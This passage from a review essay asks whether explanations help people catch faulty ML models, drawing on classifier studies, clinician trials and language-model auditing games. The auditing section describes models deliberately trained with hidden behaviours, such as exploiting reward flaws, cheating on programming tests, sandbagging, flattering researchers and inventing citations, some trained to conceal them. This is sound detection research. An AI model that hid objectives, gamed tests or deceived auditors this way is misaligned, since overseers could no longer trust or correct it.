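2. The unknown-signal measure takes images without the signal and compares the faulty model's heat maps with the sound model's. A high value means that an engineer who has only such images will see nothing unusual.
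3. The false-alarm measure takes images with the signal and compares the sound model's heat maps with the faulty model's, or with the ideal one. A high value means that an engineer might reject a model that ignores the signal.

The table gives results for SmoothGrad when the signal was a tag. SmoothGrad is a heat map method that averages over many noisy copies of an image. Two random images have a similarity score close to 0. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

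| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and ideal heat map, tag present | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sound model and ideal heat map, tag present | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Faulty and sound model, no tag | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

In the knee and dog images, the heat maps matched the ideal almost as well when the model ignored the tag as when it depended on it, so an engineer who saw the tag light up would have learned very little about whether her model depended on it. For the blur, the faulty model's heat maps scored only 0.18 to 0.30 against the ideal, so they did not highlight the right place.

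The last row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps give no warning of an unknown tag, but by their own standard the two models' heat maps were only weakly similar, so they did look different. The conclusion may still be right, because an engineer has no sound copy of the model to compare it with, and the heat maps of two sound models might differ just as much.

Concept tests revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, but they did not reveal the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, the scores for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. The researchers also looked at a method that uses image segments as concepts, so that nobody has to name them, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images.

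Influence functions, which rank training records by their effect on an output, had a similar limitation. If the engineer asked about an image that contained the signal, the top-ranked training images contained it too, but she would have to know to choose such an image.

An engineer who already suspects the tag can paste it into a few hundred images and count how many predictions change, which is easier than using any of these methods. The researchers calculated the spurious score this way.

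### Two hundred people rate the models

The researchers then recruited 200 people, including 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Participants saw heat maps, concept tests, influential training images or only the model's predictions. As in the 2020 study, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

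| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because nobody clearly rejected the model. Only concept tests combined with a warning lowered the median to 2.

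Whether a fall from 4 to 3 is a partial success depends on how the rating is used. If a hospital buys only models that its reviewers rate 4 or higher, the fall keeps the faulty model out. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the rating doesn't identify what is wrong or what to repair.

People who had no warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. Those with heat maps or concept tests rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, so these explanations apparently helped them a little. Those who saw influential training images rated both models lower, at 3, which suggests that the images only made people more doubtful in general.

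The best result in the table also looks less impressive when compared with the rating for the sound model. Participants with a warning and concept tests gave the faulty model a median rating of 2 and the sound model a 3, the same one-point gap as without the warning. The warning may have made them stricter with every model. But medians are a crude measure on a five-point scale, because a median can move by a whole point when a few people change their ratings, or stay the same when many do.

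### Professionals and their usual tools

Only about a quarter of these participants worked on machine learning, and none chose their own tools. But data scientists, who use such tools in their jobs, also had trouble with them in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to see how they used two popular tools to uncover common problems in models. The tools were SHAP and a program for additive models, which a person can read directly. The data scientists misused both tools and trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe the charts the tools produced. Kaur (2024) points to several other studies with similar findings, among both practitioners and laypeople.

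This matters for Rudin's argument because an engineer can still miss the penalty for telephone applications if they misread an additive model's curves or assume the curves are fine because the program drew them.

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) worked with practitioners who look for bugs in image classifiers. The researchers criticise the common assumption that explanations obviously suit this job, since nobody had established which kinds help with which steps. Practitioners used both visual and textual explanations, and moved between queries and free exploration in no standard order. The researchers conclude that practitioners need interactive tools that offer several kinds of explanation and some guidance.

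Experiments with fixed screens may underestimate what professionals can do, because Lapuschkin and colleagues would not have confirmed their suspicion from the heat maps alone. But freedom to explore does not guarantee that professionals will find a fault, since the data scientists could explore their models too.

### Auditing language models

In a language model, a fault may be a tendency, such as flattering users or favouring one country, that appears only in certain conversations. Researchers use auditing games to study how people find such faults. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it.

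*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues had four teams of human auditors examine a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the way the model's training rewarded answers, and the model had learned to conceal this. Three of the teams identified the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that their techniques included sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activations into features that people can label. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

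Four teams and one model are too few to compare techniques, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing the regulation of AI, inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

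The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a stricter method. These combinations gave four models for each behaviour.

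The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one of them described the behaviour. The auditor did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
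|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes what a user might say, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The agent supplies the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
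| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools only query the model and don't explain how it works. Tools that read or change its activations come closer to explanations in the sense used for predictive models. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, five of these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They barely changed the rate on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

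Such tools sometimes helped a lot with a particular behaviour. On one of the easiest models, the agent discovered the model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features related to regulation and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only query the model.

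### Clues that the auditor did not use

Many of the failures happened even though a tool had produced a useful clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for ordinary flattery.

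The agent also used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. When it had Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own as it did without them. Steering towards honesty made models admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions.

The quality tester who recommends the dog classifier after seeing a heat map highlight the bamboo has a similar problem. An explanation can contain the evidence without leading the auditor to the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents become more capable, and a stronger agent might have followed up the programming clue. The result is therefore better evidence of what this agent can find with the tools than of what the tools could reveal.

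The success rates are generous, because an auditor with ten guesses has a good chance of getting at least one right. They also don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. A company deciding whether to delay a product because of an audit would need to know that too.

### Objections to planted faults

Researchers need to know the right answer to calculate a success rate, so they plant the fault themselves. But how they plant it may decide the result. The best tool in AuditBench had success rates above 80% on models that had learned the fault from documents, and helped much less with those that had learned it from conversations. One possible reason is that a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour reproduces some of that text when it continues a passage. On the hardest models, which had learned from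 conversations and had the stricter training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this objection. They used seven methods to train 61 small language models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk might be easier to find in a model that showed it more.

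The researchers then applied four tools that examine a model's activations. For most combinations of quirk and tool, success differed substantially between training methods, and no method consistently produced the models that were easiest to audit. Models tended to be harder to audit when the researchers mixed the quirk into part of the original training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, than when they added it afterwards. Models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers were generally much harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models. But the results are a good reason not to trust a tool that has succeeded only on models trained in one way.

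The usual worry is that planted faults are too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops naturally may be more spread out. The image classifiers that Adebayo and colleagues tested also depended unusually strongly on their signals. Adding the signal changed the prediction more than 85% of the time. If people miss such an obvious fault, they will probably miss weaker ones.

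Planted faults could also be harder to find than real ones. They can be arbitrary, and expert knowledge is little help in guessing what a researcher decided to add, whereas a radiographer might think of the hospital tag without prompting. Language models also haven't been specially trained to hide most of their faults.

The alternative is to study real faults, which researchers usually recognise only in hindsight. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* gives an example from drug discovery. Control calculations and an analysis of explanations showed that neural networks that seemed to have learned how strongly compounds bind to proteins mostly remembered similar compounds from their training data. As with the source tag, explanations contributed to the discovery, but we can't infer from it how many similar faults remain undiscovered.

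### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure success on natural behaviour. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model flag responses that seemed odd. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the odd behaviour still occurred.

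In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and stated the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers could check predictions against the results of these edits, so they did not need to plant a fault. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. Claude saw the transcript either alone or with one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games.

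None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions. This held for two models under study and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools changed some answers, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. The researchers found that one tool's output explicitly described the edited part as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

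This test differs from an audit in some ways. The predictor already knew which behaviour to consider and which edit might matter, so the test could not show whether the tools help with noticing odd behaviour. The researchers also let the tools read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could change them might have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. An auditor with access to the model could make the edit and observe the result, so she would not need to predict it.

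The edits did produce explanations that people can check, for one or two dollars per investigation. A developer who reads that the parameter names caused the mistake can rename them and see whether the mistake goes away. But the method starts with a response that another model flags as odd. The pneumonia network mostly gave right answers, so this screening could miss a fault like the one it had.

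## Whether people who use a system notice that it is faulty

A doctor who uses the pneumonia model has patients to treat and, unlike an auditor, sees its scores one at a time. She can reject a score if she has reason to think it is wrong for that patient. To notice a fault in the model, she has to recognise that several scores were wrong in the same way, or right for the same bad reason, and infer that the model may be unreliable for future patients.

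A doctor often doesn't find out whether a system's score was right. A patient she sent home may recover without treatment or go to another hospital. If she treats someone for pneumonia and he gets better, he may have had something else. A loan officer learns even less, because an applicant the lender refused never gets the chance to repay. If the model wrongly refuses people who apply by telephone, those errors will never appear in the lender's records of defaults.

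### How many cases it takes

A calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose the pneumonia model was right about 90% of patients in testing, and the doctor wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 80% at her hospital. She counts the model's errors among patients whose diagnosis somebody later confirmed. If nothing has changed, she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If accuracy really has fallen, she wants an 80% chance of noticing. The number of patients she needs is approximately

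n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy (0.9) and p₁ is the new one (0.8). The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. She would need about 69 patients, or only about 19 if accuracy had fallen to 70%.

If she sees ten such patients a week and learns the diagnosis of half of them, she needs 14 weeks to collect 69 confirmed cases. If the fault affects only one patient in twenty, for example those from one nursing home, she still needs 69 confirmed cases from that group. She would have to collect 1,380 confirmed cases in total, which would take more than five years.

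Even this assumes the doctor knows which group to count. If the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for a group that makes up one in twenty patients, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If she tracked only overall accuracy, she would need about 22,600 confirmed cases to notice the drop.

Few doctors keep a written count, and those who rely on memory will probably do worse. But the calculation assumes that every error is equally informative. If a healthy colleague tries out the scanner and gets a high pneumonia score, a doctor may suspect a fault immediately.

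### What an explanation could add

An explanation could save her most of this counting, because a single case may be enough to show that the system used a wrong reason. If the heat map highlights the metal tag, she has reason to suspect the system before anyone confirms the diagnosis, even if the score turns out to be right.

Suppose again that a fault affects one patient in twenty, and that the heat map reveals it every time. The chance that she sees at least one affected patient among n patients is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 80% at 32 patients. She would reach that chance in about three weeks instead of five years.

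For this to work, the heat map has to be faithful, and she has to look at it, realise that the model shouldn't be using the bright area, and suspect that it will make the same mistake with other patients. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw explanations of models with spurious signals rarely rejected those models firmly. But most of those reviewers were not experts in the images they saw, whereas doctors know that a collarbone can't show whether someone has pneumonia.

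### Bones instead of lungs

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The US Food and Drug Administration had called for the logic of medical AI to be transparent so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The experiment tested whether clinicians notice that a model is faulty when they review its logic.

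Each clinician read the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's scores for the three diseases, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The scores came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a model with a planted bias for the other three.

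There were three versions of the bias, which MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, sets out:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

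Each biased model had one of these faults and gave standard scores for the other two diseases. According to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps for any disease with a score above 50 out of 100.

The heat maps of the biased models highlighted the wrong features. The researchers had trained the pneumonia version to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. In one published example, the heat map highlights bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the scores.

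Without AI, clinicians made 73.0% of the judgments correctly. The table shows how this changed.

| Scores came from | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | None | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model | Heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | None | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model | Heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

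With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more accurate. The heat maps may have done nothing, or they may have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost because of the biased models, but they did not recover all of it. Jabbour's description, that they had "seemingly no effect", is a fair summary of the evidence, but a moderate benefit is still possible.

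The average also understates how badly the bias misled clinicians, because it covers three diseases and the bias affected only one. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the affected one must have fallen by about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. This would be expected if they accepted the inflated scores.

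The clinicians may have missed the fault partly because they weren't expecting one of this kind. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians may need training with explanations and that text might work better than images.

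A heat map that highlights bones doesn't show that the score depends on the patient's age, so a doctor has to guess why the model would use bones. She might instead decide that the heat map is slightly inaccurate and go back to relying on the score. A sentence such as "this score would be 20 if the patient were 60" would be harder to misread, but the experiment didn't test one.

The study recorded how accurately clinicians chose diagnoses and treatments, so we can't tell from its results how many noticed that something was wrong. A clinician could distrust a score because the explanation highlighted bones and still reach the wrong diagnosis, since respiratory failure is hard to diagnose and clinicians were wrong about a quarter of the time without AI. Each clinician also saw only three patients with biased scores, too few to recognise the fault from the scores alone.

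The participants were younger than average, took part through a web survey, and were not radiologists. Radiologists might have done better because they may understand an explanation of an X-ray more easily. But an editorial published with the study pointed out that clinicians often work under time pressure, which probably makes people defer to AI more. A regulator therefore can't assume that showing a heat map will protect patients from a biased model, even if the heat map is faithful and the bias is crude.

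### A model that people expected to be wrong

People did somewhat better in an experiment reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told the 42 participants in advance that the model was imperfect. Participants predicted how many people would rent bicycles in a given hour, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, from facts such as the temperature, the wind and the time of day. They all made decisions in their jobs, but the task required no knowledge of bicycle rental.

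The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves anyone can plot. The researchers trained it on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and gave it implausible curves. For example, it predicted more rentals in high winds.

Participants first practised on 16 cases, eight that the model predicted well and eight that it predicted badly. For each case, they saw the model's prediction and its curves, made their own prediction, and then learned the true number of rentals. In the next phase, they made predictions for similar cases without feedback and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

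The researchers then asked participants eight questions about where the model went wrong. For each, participants had to pick the range of a feature, such as a band of wind speeds, in which the model differed most from one trained on all the data. They chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. If each answer was either known or guessed at random, participants knew about one in five. They therefore did better than the model even though they could not locate most of its weak regions.

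The participants may have used common sense instead of insight into the model. Most people know that cyclists dislike strong wind, and could correct a prediction without learning anything about the model. Even moving each prediction towards one's own guess could reduce the error, because two independent mistakes partly cancel out. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate insight into the model from intuition about bicycles.

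The experiment also can't show whether the curves helped, because every participant saw them. The two groups differed only in the help they got with reading the curves. One group could ask a chatbot based on an OpenAI language model, while the other had written questions and answers. The chatbot group located 34% of the weak regions and had an average error of 101, compared with 31% and 98 for the other group. Neither difference was significant. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies the curves, the help and the feedback separately.

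Several things could explain why these participants corrected their model and Jabbour's clinicians mostly didn't. Kruschel's participants were warned to expect mistakes, learned the true answer after each practice case, and spent 74 minutes on average. Their model also failed on half of the practice cases, and a fault that frequent is much easier to notice than one that affects one patient in twenty. A hospital can give clinicians the same warning and some of the feedback, but it is unlikely to install a model that is wrong that often.

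### A procedure for reading explanations

People may miss a fault in an explanation because they have no method for finding it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a method adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army developed to help soldiers learn from training exercises.

The AI in the study played a strategy game based on StarCraft II against another AI. In each of up to 40 rounds, it decided what to buy and where to send its troops. Khanna and colleagues call a visibly bad decision a failure and the faulty reasoning behind it a fault. To find a fault, participants had to identify the part of the explanation that revealed the faulty reasoning. They were familiar with this kind of game, so they could judge whether a move made sense.

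The review has seven steps:

1. A facilitator describes the domain.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The user states what did happen.
5. The user describes why it happened.
6. The user writes down what she has learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, she writes down what she has learned from all of them together.

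Everyone in the study could watch the game and had a full explanation of the AI's reasoning. People who followed the procedure were more likely than the others to find each fault, and on average almost six times as likely. A larger share of what they reported really was a fault.

Because the explanations were the same in both groups, the difference must come from what people did with them. The last step explicitly prompts people to generalise, which busy users would otherwise have to do on their own. Khanna and colleagues also found signs that labelling faults helped people think beyond single instances, and they suspect this contributed to the result.

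We can't tell from a ratio of six how many faults people still missed, because six times a small chance can still be small. Both groups were also looking for faults, as an auditor would, while a doctor on a ward is looking for a diagnosis. But a hospital could make the doctor's task more like the auditor's by having doctors review a sample of the model's scores once a month. With the biased pneumonia model, someone would have to say aloud at step 5 why the collarbones were bright.

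Practice at finding errors doesn't necessarily make people better at using the system afterwards. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) expected that a debugging exercise, in which people critically examined an AI's performance, would help them judge when to follow it. In an experiment with 234 participants, people relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The researchers think seeing its weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it. A doctor who knows that the model is faulty but not where the faults are can only become more suspicious of all its scores, including the right ones.

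### Telling users where the system fails

If a developer already knows about a fault, they can tell users about it, so users don't have to find it themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements of how well a system performs on particular kinds of case. For example, a spam filter might come with a note that it wrongly flags about half of all marketing emails. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish these behaviour descriptions from explanations of why a system produced an output, but the descriptions are still global explanations in the broader sense of the word.

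The study had 225 participants, who identified birds, satellite images or fake reviews. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and 25 had the same AI with descriptions of its behaviour. Everyone labelled 30 items, 20 from the dataset as a whole and 10 from two groups on which the AI did much worse. For those 10, the people given descriptions saw how accurate the AI was on items of that type.

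Cabrera and colleagues found that the descriptions could make people more accurate, because people corrected the AI on the items with a description and relied on it more for the rest. The greater reliance makes sense because a user who knows where a system is weak has less reason to doubt it elsewhere. This is the opposite of the general suspicion in the debugging experiment.

The benefit of describing an AI's mistakes to users varied. A description adds little if users can already see that the answer is wrong, and it can't help much if they don't know the right answer. For example, telling users that an AI confuses two species of bird is useful only if they can tell the species apart. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

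Cabrera and colleagues concluded from earlier research that a description should be simple, concern a common or serious failure, and suggest what to do about it. People who see warnings all the time start to ignore them. The description "The model overestimates the risk of telephone applicants" meets all three conditions. A loan officer who reads it can tell which scores to question and in which direction they are likely to be wrong.

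Developers may not repair a fault even when they know about it. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways, and some avoided updates for that reason. The data needed for a repair can also be expensive or hard to collect.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) applies a similar idea to parole. Participants saw a chart of the model's possible ethnic bias with each decision, and the study reports that this made their decisions fairer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) suggests showing users what is in the training data so they can see which kinds of cases it lacks. This could warn them about a weakness nobody has measured yet, but the suggestion is untested.

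The wrong information can have the opposite effect. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether adding material to the explanations of a discriminatory model, in one condition statistics about its accuracy, would persuade people that the model was fair and useful. As the title indicates, the added material led to unjustified support. Even a correct figure for overall accuracy can reassure people about a model that treats one group badly, because they would need the figure for that group to see the problem.

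Behaviour descriptions mean that users don't have to work out a system's accuracy from their own cases, because someone with more data measures it for them. A developer with thousands of confirmed cases can measure the accuracy for telephone applicants in an afternoon. But she has to think of measuring it, so descriptions don't help with faults that nobody has found.

### Checking outputs instead of explaining them

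Nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) that explanations are the wrong way to protect users. They say that a faithful explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for most end users, while one simple enough to understand leaves out or distorts what the network does.

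They propose that experts in the subject should instead test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. Users could then rely on the certificate, much as patients rely on their doctors. Their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

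The sample-size calculation supports part of this argument. One doctor would need more than five years to notice a fall in accuracy for one patient in twenty, but a hospital that pools the records of 50 such doctors could notice it in under six weeks. The hospital can also have someone confirm the diagnoses, which a single user can't.

The dilemma is less convincing, because a counterfactual can be both simple and true. Afroogh and colleagues also cite Jabbour's study, in which accuracy fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw explanations. The explanations didn't solve the problem, but accuracy fell by 11.3 points without them, so the result isn't evidence that they made the problem worse.

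Their proposal is also narrower than the title suggests. They criticize the hope that an explanation on the screen will show ordinary users when to trust an opaque system. They do not criticize readable models, they accept that explanation tools help developers debug, and they want research into the inner workings of models to continue.

The main objection to relying on verification is that a test finds only the failures somebody thought to test for. The pneumonia network did very well on images from its own hospitals, and the researchers discovered its weakness because they also tested it on images from Indiana. Testing every possible group of patients wouldn't solve the problem, because it would produce too many false alarms. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, taken two at a time, define 180 groups. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, a sound model would produce about nine false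 alarms.

Paracetamol also differs from a diagnostic model in that its effect depends on human bodies, which are much the same in every hospital. The pneumonia model's accuracy depended on local habits, such as where technicians put the tag, so a certificate from one hospital may be little evidence that the model works in another.

Testing can miss even a fault that people have thought of. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a hospital model that scores patients' risk. Its scores fell when recent laboratory results were missing, apparently because the model had learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. A clinician could take a falling score as good news when the only change was that the laboratory results were out of date.

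Researchers had anticipated this problem. An earlier evaluation simulated measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect, but it left out the moments when important measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. The fault became clear from logs of the model in use. BEACON also appeared to be changing the behaviour it depended on. In the logs, clinicians ordered laboratory tests in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of other periods.

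Explanations can suggest tests that nobody had planned. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of their horse pictures only because a heat map had drawn attention to it. But this helps only if somebody notices what the explanation shows, and most of the clinicians in Jabbour's study apparently either did not notice or did not act on it. The limits of testing are therefore more a reason to give explanations to people whose job is to look for faults than a reason to expect users to find those faults.

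Users can still contribute because, unlike testers, they have contact with every patient. For BEACON, they might not even need an explanation of how the model works. If the screen showed "last blood test nine hours ago" next to a falling score, with a note that scores drop when results are old, a nurse could order a new test.

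## From noticing a fault to stopping use

The nurse who orders a new blood test helps one patient, but the same model still scores the next patient. To protect that patient, someone has to stop using the model, at least for similar patients. Explanations can help with only some of the steps needed to get from the first suspicion to that decision.

### Five steps to withdrawal

Suppose a doctor sees a heat map from the pneumonia model that highlights the metal tag in the corner of the image.

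| Step | What has to happen | What an explanation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | She notices that something is wrong with a score | It can reveal a bad reason before anyone knows whether the score was right |
| Attribution | She decides that the model is at fault, not an unusual patient or a poor image | It can reveal the same bad reason in many cases |
| Comparison | She judges that patients would do better without the model | It can help identify which patients the fault affects, but not how well doctors do without the model |
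| Authority | She can switch the model off, or reach somebody who can | It gives her no authority, though it may help her persuade others |
| Action | She or somebody else switches it off | Very little |

If any step fails, the model stays in use. Suppose half of the doctors who see such heat maps suspect a fault, and 70% of those who reach each later step complete it. Then about 12% of the doctors get the model withdrawn. Clearer heat maps that made every doctor suspicious would double this to 24%. But in a hospital where doctors have no say over the model, clearer heat maps would not help them get it withdrawn.

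The comparison is difficult because a faulty system can still be better than none. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw no heat maps became 2.9 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and 11.3 points less accurate with a biased one. If a hospital's model worked like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, doctors would do better on average without it only if the fault affected more than about one patient in five. If the fault affected one in twenty, doctors' average accuracy would still be about 2.2 points higher with the model than without it, but they would be less accurate for the affected patients.

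A doctor who is sure that the model is faulty may still have good reason to keep using it for some patients. Withdrawing it only for the patients affected by the fault would be better than keeping it for everyone or switching it off completely. An explanation can help if it shows who those patients are.

### People who abandon a better forecaster

People sometimes stop using a system that has no particular fault. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They received facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's rank among their classmates. A model also predicted the ranks from the same facts.

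Before choosing between the model's forecasts and their own, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose which forecasts would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice applied to all ten, so rejecting the model was more like withdrawal than an override, because people couldn't return to it for a difficult case.

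Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose the model, although it was more accurate than they were. In the group that saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23.1 percentiles on average and the participants by 26.7. The table gives people's average confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
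|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People lost confidence in the model when they saw its mistakes, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

The result also held when participants ranked US states by the number of departing air passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen its forecasts. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only participants who had seen the model do better, the difference was not significant in the first of two studies with this task, but it was significant when they repeated the study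 with 1,036 people.

Unrealistic expectations may explain some of the disappointment. In the repeat, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. People who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15.

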